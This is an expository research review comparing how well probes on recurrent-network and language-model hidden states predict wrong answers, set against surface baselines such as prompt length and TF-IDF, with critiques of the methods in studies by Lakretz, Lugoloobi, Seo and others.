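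The correction prevented a third of the errors on the original sentences and a sixth of those on the nonsense versions. The state after the subject therefore affects the verb, which a probe alone can't show. Some of the prevented errors may still have begun after the subject, because a stronger early signal could also protect the network from a later problem. The procedure needs the correct answer, so it can't repair errors in practice.

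### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set the activation of each unit in the same network to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb the higher probability. Zeroing only two of the units consistently reduced accuracy to around chance or below in the hardest sentences, unit 988 for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones.

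| Sentence | Intact network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near Pat greet the guy | 68.9% | 39.9% | little change |

"Little change" means a fall of less than 10 percentage points. Each row covers 600 sentences with the same structure and different words.

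The two units keep the subject's number through the memory cell. An LSTM updates each cell value $C_t$ as follows:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new information, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates. If $f_t$ is close to 1 and $i_t$ is close to 0, the new word barely changes the cell's value. Lakretz and colleagues found another unit that stays active from the subject to the verb, and its connections push the gates of both number units towards these settings.

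They also found ten units in the second layer that track only the number of the most recent noun. To see how the rest of the network encodes number, they trained a probe on the activations at the subject, leaving out the two number units. In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, the probe's AUROC fell to about zero at the second noun, meaning it ranked singular and plural subjects in almost exactly the wrong order. Probes on the two number units stayed accurate.

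An observation by Lakretz and colleagues suggests a different origin for the errors. The two number units almost always carried the correct number, even when the network favoured the wrong verb. The researchers suspect that the units tracking the last noun outweighed these two, but they give no counts for the observation and leave it for later work.

The explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding by Giulianelli and colleagues that the model encoded the subject's number poorly from the start in sentences it got wrong. A probe on a whole layer combines the two number units with hundreds of others, so it can give the wrong number even when those two units encode the right one. The studies also used different sentences, which might have led to different kinds of error. Neither study tested whether this explains the disagreement.

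The choice of units matters for predicting errors. A measure that follows the last noun would predict an error in every sentence with an attractor, including the many that the network gets right. It would use internal states to detect a feature already visible in the input. Lakretz and colleagues did not test such a predictor, but the intact network's accuracy ranged from 68.9 to 100 per cent depending on the sentence pattern, so the pattern alone would predict a good share of the errors in their test.

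### Basque suffixes

A hidden state can contain information that the network's output doesn't reflect. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, found signs of this in Basque, where a suffix on a noun phrase marks its number and case (grammatical role). They removed these suffixes, trained an LSTM to restore them, and then trained probes to predict number and case from the LSTM's hidden states.

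| | Number | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest value | 67.3% | 61.7% |
| Probe, words the network got right | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Probe, words the network got wrong | 74.7% | 69.7% |

The figures support a weaker claim than Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that the state largely contains the required information even when the network predicts the wrong suffix. The baseline in the first row is for words the network got right, and the paper gives none for words it got wrong. If that baseline were similar, the probes would beat it by only about 8 points.

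A wrong suffix can also be partly correct. For example, *-a* marks a singular noun in the absolutive case and *-ari* marks a singular noun in the dative, the case for the recipient of something, so a network that writes *-a* instead of *-ari* has the wrong case but the correct number. A probe could then recover the number from the same information that the network used for its output.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors. A simple rule of thumb would link each noun to its closest verb, which fails when the noun belongs to another verb. They trained probes to predict whether a word and its closest verb belonged together. In sentences with *da* ("is"), a linear probe was correct for 70.2 per cent of the words whose suffix the network had restored correctly and 56.2 per cent of the others. For a probe with an extra layer, the figures were 75.6 and 69.3 per cent. The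 gap shrank by more than half, which suggests that the information was often still there but harder for a linear probe to extract.

Basque word order is fairly free, so Ravfogel and colleagues used a network that, like BERT, reads in both directions. The states of such a network can't show where in the sentence an error begins.

### Predicting errors from a state machine

Golshanrad and Faghih built an error predictor called DeepCover, a decision tree based on six features of a network's path through clusters of hidden states. They tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits and spoken commands, and compared it with DeepStellar, an earlier method that divides the space of hidden states into a grid.

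| Task | Network | AUROC with DeepCover | AUROC with DeepStellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Simple recurrent network | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Digits | LSTM | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Digits | GRU | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Spoken commands | LSTM | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Spoken commands | GRU | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The AUROCs are high, but the path contributes little to them. Golshanrad and Faghih calculated how much each feature contributed to the tree's decisions. Two features accounted for 91 per cent of the total: the share of training inputs ending in the same cluster that received the same label, and the number of such inputs. Both depend only on the final cluster and the network's answer. The four features that describe the path contributed the other 9 per cent, with less than 1 per cent coming from the probability of the whole path.

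DeepCover therefore mainly checks whether the network gave the usual answer for its final state. A low share means similar states led to several different answers, which probably also makes the network less confident. Golshanrad and Faghih don't compare their predictor with the network's own confidence.

They also do not compare it with features of the input. This omission matters because they collected the errors on a generated test set. They describe making such test sets by rotating and zooming images and by adding noise to recordings or changing their speed and pitch. If a network fails mostly on heavily altered inputs, a simple measure of rotation or background noise might predict its errors just as well.

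### Mismatch with the next input

In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (September 2026), Gupta and Tabas include a comparison with predictors built from the input, but they look for prediction error, a mismatch with the next input, rather than wrong answers.

Gupta and Tabas turned 700 compositions by Bach into sequences of tokens, each recording which of the twelve notes of the scale were sounding. They added random noise and trained GRUs to recover the clean notes. Nothing in this training required the networks to predict what came next. Afterwards they froze each network and trained a linear readout to predict the next token from the hidden state. The prediction error is the difference between the actual token $x_t$ and this prediction:

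$$e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_{t \mid t-1}$$

They then trained a second readout to recover $e_t$ from the hidden state after the new token arrived. They counted this as evidence that the state encodes prediction error only if the readout recovered $e_t$ more accurately than the same kind of regression applied to the current and previous noisy inputs. In a network with 64 units and moderate noise, the readout was more accurate for all 140 test compositions.

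The result held for networks with at least 64 units when the standard deviation of the noise was between 0.15 and just under 0.6, but not for networks with fewer than 32 units. Gupta and Tabas attribute the need for moderate noise to how much information a single token carries. They estimate that when the noise is below 0.15, one noisy token is enough to identify all twelve notes more than 99 per cent of the time, so memory and prediction add little. Above 0.4, this falls below 27 per cent, and the inputs become too unreliable for the network to learn the patterns in the music.

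The benchmark has two disadvantages. It receives only the last two inputs, whereas the hidden state can reflect the whole piece so far. The prediction $\hat{x}_{t \mid t-1}$ also comes from the network's previous state, so the target contains information that the benchmark never receives. The comparison shows that the hidden state holds more than a linear combination of the last two inputs. A benchmark given a longer stretch of music might do better.

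An internal measure can be misleading without a control. Gupta and Tabas also measured displacement, the size of the change in the hidden state at each step. In one composition, squared displacement had a correlation of 0.85 with the squared size of the prediction error. But the state also changes more when the notes change more. After controlling for the change in the notes, the average correlation for networks of this size was at most 0.29.

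### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies tested whether internal states predict wrong answers better than the input does. Golshanrad and Faghih predicted wrong answers but had no surface baseline, while Gupta and Tabas had an input baseline but predicted something else. Hupkes and colleagues, Lakretz and colleagues, and Ravfogel and colleagues used internal states to explain how a network works or where it fails. Giulianelli and colleagues matched their sentences in a way that ruled out distance and attractor position as explanations, but not relative clauses, rare words or the subject's number.

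Agreement would be a good task for the missing test, because Linzen and colleagues have collected more than a million suitable sentences. The baseline would include the number of attractors, the distance to the verb, whether there is a relative clause, and whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers could then add a probe's output after each word in turn and measure how much the forecast improves on new sentences. If the output at the subject improved it, the network's state would contain information about the error that the surface features lack, even before the network had read any attractor. For a warning system that doesn't need the correct answer, they could check whether the probe's output switches between singular and plural from the subject to the verb.

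## Language models: forecasting a wrong answer from the prompt

Researchers have predicted language models' wrong answers from hidden states and, separately, from the text of the question, using the same questions and labels for both. This comparison is missing for recurrent networks. Most of the researchers use only the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

### The comparison step by step

1. Collect questions, have the model answer them, label the results, and divide the questions into training, validation and test sets.
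2. Store the end-of-prompt states and train a probe on them.
3. Train the surface baselines on the same questions and labels, and tune them on the same validation questions.
4. Compute the AUROC of every predictor on the test questions.
5. Train one more predictor on the hidden states and surface features together, and measure how much it improves on the surface features alone.

The result of step 5 is the gain:

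$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{surface and hidden}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{surface})$$

A small gain may be luck, so it needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the *bootstrap*. Researchers draw a new test set of the same size from the test questions, with replacement, so that some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the gain on this set, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which has four answers per question, draws whole questions instead of single answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

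A predictor that combines hidden states with surface features is easy to get wrong. Earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers and several surface features together into a few weighted sums. In one dataset, the surface features kept only 0.011 per cent of the weight, so the combined predictor did no better than one using the hidden states alone. The current version compresses only the hidden states and adds the surface features afterwards.

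Many studies stop at step 4, including the most extensive one, by Lugoloobi and colleagues. Without the combined predictor, they can show that a probe predicts errors better than the baselines, but not how much the probe and the baselines overlap.

### Maths problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested seven models. Six were small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 family or built on it. Some of these were specialised for maths or code. The seventh was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason at low, medium or high effort before it answers.

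| Benchmark | Content | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Secondary-school competition problems | 640 | 160 | 2,975 |
| MATH | Competition problems | 6,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 4,784 | 1,195 | 1,319 |
| AIME | Harder competition problems | 598 | 149 | 30 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming tasks | 458 | 114 | 341 |

One surface baseline used the number of words in the prompt. The other used TF-IDF (weighted word counts), computed after reducing each word to its dictionary form and dropping very common words.

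On the AMC problems, the target was the model's success rate, measured over 50 answers for the Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates, which is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
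| GPT-OSS, low effort | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The probe scores highest in every row. When GPT-OSS reasons at higher effort, the probe's score falls by 0.18 and TF-IDF's by 0.17, so the hidden states lose little of their advantage over the text. The problems become harder to rank by success rate, probably because many now share the same rate. At high effort, the model solved 84 per cent of them by majority vote.

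The AMC problems also come with a difficulty score computed from the results of students who took the competition. Probes on the same hidden states predicted this score much better than they predicted the models' own success. Their rank correlations with the score were 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for TF-IDF. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues used the score itself to forecast GPT-OSS's failures, it did worse than the probe at every level of effort, so what is hard for students is only a partial guide to what is hard for the model.

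The most reliable figures for predicting whether an answer is right come from MATH and GSM8K, which have thousands of test questions. These AUROCs are for the majority vote over five answers.

| | MATH: probe | MATH: TF-IDF | GSM8K: probe | GSM8K: TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.838 | 0.771 | 0.717 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.568 |
| GPT-OSS, low | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.670 |
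| GPT-OSS, medium | 0.842 | 0.781 | 0.660 | 0.580 |
| GPT-OSS, high | 0.855 | 0.783 | 0.680 | 0.627 |

The probe did better in all ten comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.08 on MATH and by 0.05 to 0.22 on GSM8K. For the two Qwen models, length had an AUROC of about 0.7 on MATH and 0.6 on GSM8K. Length slightly outperformed TF-IDF on GSM8K, even though TF-IDF captures more detail about the text.

### Averages that depend on a few questions

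Lugoloobi and colleagues base two of their conclusions on the average AUROC over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. This average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 5,000 MATH problems.

Length does better than the linear probe in one row of Lugoloobi and colleagues' averages, the one for greedy answers from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. Length has an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe and 0.63 for TF-IDF. A nonlinear probe of the hidden states, a small neural network with one hidden layer, reaches 0.75. The row is hard to interpret because this model solved none of the AIME problems with greedy decoding. AUROC compares successes with failures, so it is undefined for AIME here, and Lugoloobi and colleagues don't explain how they computed the average.

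Their more prominent finding is that the probe's average AUROC falls from 0.78 when GPT-OSS uses low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rises from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder for a linear probe to predict. But the accuracy figures are for MATH alone, where the AUROC didn't fall.

| Linear probe | Low | Medium | High |
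|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of the three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC, not in the average | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At high effort, GPT-OSS solved 28 of the 30 problems, so the AUROC is computed from 56 pairs of one failure and one success. The probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly, which gives 0.375. Each of the two failures appears in half of the pairs, so a different score for one of them could change the AUROC by up to 0.5.

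The same two failures explain why a nonlinear probe seems to recover the lost information. At high effort it averages 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the hidden states still contain the information, but in a form that a linear probe can't use. The nonlinear probe scored 0.858 on AIME, but its scores on MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610) were lower than the linear probe's.

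The AMC problems, where GPT-OSS still failed on almost 500 test questions at high effort, give better evidence for a smaller decline. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 and that of TF-IDF fell from 0.692 to 0.625, so the probe's lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.07. On MATH, the probe's AUROC is 0.846 for the version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for maths and 0.739 for the version trained on the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. A plausible explanation is that when a model reasons for longer, more of the outcome depends on what happens after the prompt.

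### Sending questions to different models

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used their probes to decide which model should answer each question. They could choose between two Qwen-based models and GPT-OSS at three levels of effort. For each option $i$, a probe estimated the chance of success $\hat{p}_i$. The router picked the option with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda \hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the option's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters.

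| Method on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS at high effort for every question | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| GPT-OSS at medium effort for every question | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router with text embeddings from a separate model | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Router with probes | 92.1% | $12.56 |

The probe router matched the accuracy of high effort at about 69 per cent lower cost. But most of this saving is possible without a probe, since using medium effort for every question saved 71 per cent and lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The text-based router saved little because it sent 94 per cent of the questions to the most expensive option. The probe router clearly did better than that, but Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test a router that used TF-IDF or length.

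### Code, and removing prompt length from the hidden states

Lugoloobi and colleagues counted a programming task as a success if at least one of five programs passed the tests. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.90 for the two Qwen coding models, 0.81 for the version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS. Length reached only 0.59 to 0.64, but TF-IDF reached 0.86 for one of the Qwen coding models. The words of a programming task, unlike its length, can therefore predict much of what the hidden states predict.

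This result matters for *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which uses prompt length as its only surface baseline. The study tested one model, Qwen3-4B, on 444 tasks from the same benchmark. The model's first program passed the tests for 40 per cent of the tasks. A linear probe used the 2,560-dimensional hidden state at the last prompt token.

The study residualised the hidden states to remove the effect of length. From each number $h_j$ in the state, it subtracted the prediction of a straight line in the prompt length $\ell$, fitted on the training tasks:

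$$h_j' = h_j - (a_j + b_j\,\ell)$$

For example, prompts of 100, 200 and 300 tokens might have values of 2, 5 and 5 for one number in the hidden state.

| Prompt length | Value | Prediction of the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 300 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The residuals no longer rise with length, but they still separate the middle prompt from the other two. Removing length with a straight-line fit can therefore leave some information about length in the hidden state.

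| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length | 0.657 |

The probe's score falls by only 0.039 when the study controls for prompt length. Nonlinear effects of length are unlikely to explain the rest, because three nonlinear predictors given only the prompt length scored at most 0.657. The study reports intervals of about ±0.01, but these come from 50 different splits of the same 444 tasks into training and test sets. The uncertainty about new tasks is larger, roughly ±0.03 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, but still far too small to account for the gap.

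The result rules out length as the main explanation, but the task's wording, topic or difficulty could still explain it. Residualising the states removes only the part of these that a linear function of length can predict. A TF-IDF baseline would be a much harder test, since one reached 0.86 on LiveCodeBench for another model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ.

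### Questions about facts

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that a text predictor can predict errors better than a probe on familiar kinds of questions but worse on new kinds. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained their predictors on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested them on other trivia questions and on five further datasets.

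Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. They averaged the end-of-prompt states of the questions that the model answered correctly to get $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and those of the others to get $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The direction from one average to the other is $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, and a new state $h$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

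where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. If the averages are (3,1) and (1,1), for instance, the midpoint is (2,1) and a state at (2.5,4) gets a score of 0.5. The score depends only on how far the state lies towards the correct side, so the 4 makes no difference.

The text baseline was an assessor, here a logistic regression on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

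| Test questions | Text embeddings | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries that cities belong to | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text embeddings beat the probe for five of the six models. On the other four datasets, excluding GSM8K, the probe beat the text embeddings in 23 of 24 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, however, the model's stated confidence was the best predictor, scoring 0.91 to the probe's 0.84.

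The probe did well on simple arithmetic questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on word problems that take several steps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent correctness on facts and correctness in mathematical reasoning in different directions. Results from Lugoloobi and colleagues fit this suggestion. Their probes trained on MATH had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for most models, so the hidden states contain information about success on word problems that a probe trained on trivia doesn't use.

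Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the hidden states, which they conclude contain information about the model's own abilities that the meaning of the question doesn't. But their comparison changes the classifier as well as the input. They use a difference of two averages for the hidden states and a logistic regression on 3,072 numbers for the text embeddings, and the regression has much more freedom to fit peculiarities of the trivia questions. To separate the two explanations, one would need to apply the difference of averages to the text embeddings too.

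Some models also answered "I don't know", which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as incorrect. The questions that got this answer had even lower scores than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. Part of the AUROC for those models therefore comes from predicting that the model will decline to answer, which is easier than predicting a false answer.

### Success before the reasoning starts

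In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt predict if its step-by-step reasoning will reach the right answer. They used two models and three maths datasets, with 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems for each pair of model and dataset. Their probe was a neural network with three hidden layers. As a text baseline, they gave a similar classifier embeddings from BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018.

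The researchers selected equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing is 50 per cent accurate. The figures below are accuracies and can't be compared with the AUROCs above.

| Model and problems | Text with BERT | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra with answer options | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiad problems | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% |
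| Mistral 7B, algebra with answer options | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Mistral 7B, olympiad problems | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe is more accurate in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. The labels also contain errors. GPT-4o mini graded all of Mistral's answers, and on Llama's test answers its grades matched human grades 91 to 95 per cent of the time.

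Afzal and colleagues argue that BERT is limited to shallow features of the language, while the hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations. The comparison doesn't establish this, because BERT may be poor at predicting how hard a maths problem is, and a stronger text model might have closed the gap.

Their later measurements also raise doubts about that explanation. If the probe mainly detected calculation mistakes, its accuracy should have risen as the model wrote out its calculations. For Llama on the olympiad problems, accuracy instead fell slightly, from 76.4 per cent before the model wrote anything to 75.9 per cent once it had finished. On the algebra problems it did rise, from 60.0 to 69.4 per cent for Llama and from 64.7 to 80.2 per cent for Mistral.

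### How the baseline decides the verdict

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* completes the comparison and measures the gain from combining predictors. Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The study collected four answers to each of 170 GSM8K problems and obtained these AUROCs.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
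| Three length features | 0.687 |
| Three confidence features | 0.569 |
| All six features | 0.731 |
| Hidden states | 0.745 |
| Hidden states and all six features | 0.797 |

The hidden states clearly outperform length alone, with an AUROC 0.058 higher, but they outperform all six features by only 0.014. Adding them to those features still increases the AUROC by 0.066 (95 per cent interval 0.021 to 0.112), so the hidden states add information even though they are hardly better by themselves. The study counts confidence as a surface feature, but confidence comes from the network's output probabilities, so it can't be computed from the text alone.

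The study averaged these hidden states over the prompt and the model's reasoning, up to just before the final answer, rather than taking them at the end of the prompt. One of the length features is the number of tokens the model had already written.

The study also found faults in this experiment. The text given to the probe ended at the final-answer marker or the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so the answer key affected where it stopped. The model could write only 224 tokens, which was often too few. On 600 other problems, 60.6 per cent of answers counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the supposed errors were therefore unfinished solutions, which length features are likely to predict well.

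Each logic question in the study gives facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A question's *proof depth* is the number of rules one has to apply to answer it. The table shows how much the hidden states add to different baselines at three points in the process.

| Questions | When the study measured the states | Baseline | Gain in AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
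| 599 fresh logic questions | Before the final answer | Length and confidence | 0.095 (0.012 to 0.177) |
| The same questions | Before the final answer | Length, confidence, proof depth and prompt length | 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) |
| 1,164 harder logic questions | 48 tokens into the answer | Confidence | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| The same questions | 48 tokens into the answer | Confidence and six question features | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
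| The same questions | End of the prompt | Six question features | 0.026 (−0.010 to 0.058) |
| 2,000 GSM8K problems | End of the prompt | Prompt length and number of solution steps | 0.012 (−0.093 to 0.122) |
| 600 other GSM8K problems | End of the prompt | A baseline with an AUROC of 0.445 | 0.167 (0.042 to 0.285) |

On the fresh logic questions, the gain was no longer clear once the baseline included proof depth and prompt length. On an earlier set of 680 questions, a gain of 0.106 (0.054 to 0.165) remained after the same addition. Even a clear gain before the final answer may not be a forecast, because in more than half of the readable answers to 510 of those earlier questions, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by that point.

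The last three rows come closest to a forecast from the prompt alone. In these rows, the end-of-prompt state clearly improves only on a baseline that ranks answers slightly worse than guessing. It adds little measurable improvement over the more informative baselines. The intervals are wide because Ouro-RLTT answers 90 to 95 per cent of these questions correctly, leaving few failures to analyse. A moderate gain on GSM8K therefore remains possible.

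These baselines are unusually strong. The six question features include the correct option, and the number of solution steps comes from a reference solution, so a warning system wouldn't have either. Generated logic questions also have an exact proof depth, which MATH problems lack. The results are therefore compatible with the lead of 0.06 to 0.08 over TF-IDF that Lugoloobi and colleagues found on MATH. That lead might shrink or disappear if the baseline were a good measure of how many steps each problem takes.

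### The states before the end of the prompt

None of these experiments predicts a model's own wrong answers from the sequence of its internal states as it reads the prompt word by word. Lugoloobi and colleagues try several tokens, but only fixed ones that a chat system adds after the question.

In one side experiment, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* averages the states at every prompt token, which discards word order. On 510 logic questions, a probe on this average had an AUROC 0.097 higher than that of a predictor based on prompt length and proof depth (−0.006 to 0.199). On the 599 fresh questions, the difference was −0.038 (−0.111 to 0.038). Both ranges include zero, so neither difference is clear.

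Ashok and May trained a linear classifier on the middle-layer state at every token of the question and measured its accuracy separately at different positions. Accuracy was close to chance for tokens in the first quarter of the question, then rose steadily, with a large jump at the final tokens.

Their target, however, was the model's eventual answer, whether right or wrong. Low accuracy at the start is also unsurprising, since even a person who knew the model well couldn't predict its answer before reading most of the question. Without comparison to a text predictor given the same number of words, the curve doesn't show how much the hidden states contribute at each point.

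Ashok and May also report that their probes could not identify in advance which multiple-choice questions a model would get wrong, and explain that doing so requires knowledge the model lacks. Their test is stricter than measuring AUROC, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the AUROCs above. Their system makes a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold at which at least 90 per cent of its predictions on validation questions were correct, and a probe with a moderate AUROC may never reach that threshold. A model can also guess the right option by chance, which makes its errors harder to predict. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for that reason.

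Changes in the hidden state from token to token do have some relation to errors once the model is writing. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured displacement at every layer and every token of the answer. They averaged it with more weight on the layers where the state changed most from the layer below:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{t,\ell}\,\lVert h_{\ell,t} - h_{\ell,t-1}\rVert$$

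Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and the weights $W_{t,\ell}$ add up to 1 at each token. In models trained to reason at length, the measure tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, mainly on maths and science questions. Answer length was also a competitive predictor, because these models write less on problems they solve. In one model, the measure still predicted correctness among answers of similar length.

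Furuya and Tanimura deliberately excluded the prompt, so their result doesn't show whether displacement while the model reads the question also predicts its errors. A researcher could test this with little extra computation by adding the displacement or surprisal of the prompt's tokens to a baseline that already contains TF-IDF, length and the end-of-prompt probe.

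## Whether the hidden states know more than the question reveals

Probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt usually predict a language model's wrong answers better than length or TF-IDF does. This may be only because hidden states contain more information about the question than those features do. For example, a trivia question about an obscure film is hard for almost any language model, and hidden states may reflect the film's obscurity far more clearly than a word count can. A probe could then predict the error without using anything specific to the model being tested.

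If a test set combines easy questions about events within a model's training period with questions about later events, the date of the event almost determines whether the model is right. A classifier can then predict errors just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks this link by adding obscure questions about earlier events, which the model also gets wrong. It also compares each probe with a logistic regression on the question's year, topic, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's improvement over that baseline as evidence of information inside the model.

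### Two kinds of information

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) divides the information in a hidden state into two kinds. *Question-side information* is what any capable reader could extract from the question, such as its topic or format. *Model-side information* is specific to the network under study, such as whether it has stored the fact it needs. Suppose a model is weak on history but has learned a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that relies on the topic will forecast an error on a question about Lincoln, while one that uses model-side information could forecast a correct answer.

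Seo and colleagues describe three shortcuts that let a predictor succeed with question-side information alone. The first is an incomplete answer key. ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, includes one about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that questions about someone's field of work tend to be marked wrong. The second shortcut is topic, because a model's success rate varies widely between topics. The third is the format of the question. On the trivia set Mintaka, Llama 3 8B answered 73 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 40 per cent of those with a numerical answer.

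### Measuring what the question gives away

Finding every shortcut by hand would be hopeless, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect, which they call the *Approximate Question-side Effect* (AQE):

1. Llama 3 8B answers the questions, and the researchers label each answer right or wrong.
2. A separate network called sBERT turns each question into an embedding.
3. A classifier learns to predict from these embeddings whether Llama was right.
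4. The classifier's score on the test questions is the AQE.

sBERT can recognise a question's topic and format, but with only 22.7 million parameters it can't store many facts. Seo and colleagues therefore assume that its embeddings contain no information about which facts Llama has learned. They subtract the AQE from the score of a probe on Llama's hidden states and treat the difference as the contribution of model-side information.

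They also prepared versions of the datasets with fewer shortcuts. In some they removed certain types of question, and in others they tested the predictors only on topics missing from the training data. Their own dataset, Explain, contains requests for a longer explanation of a person, place or work.

| Questions | AQE (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
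| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.12 |
| Mintaka, the same with new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

The differences are calculated from the AUROCs in each row, and two don't match the published values. For HotpotQA, Seo and colleagues report 0.12, apparently because they subtracted the AQE of a different dataset, HaluEval. For Mintaka, they report 0.09, which doesn't match their own scores.

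The probe scores 0.888 on ParaRel, but sBERT comes close at 0.826 without any access to Llama. On new topics, the probe's score falls to 0.703. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave similar results.

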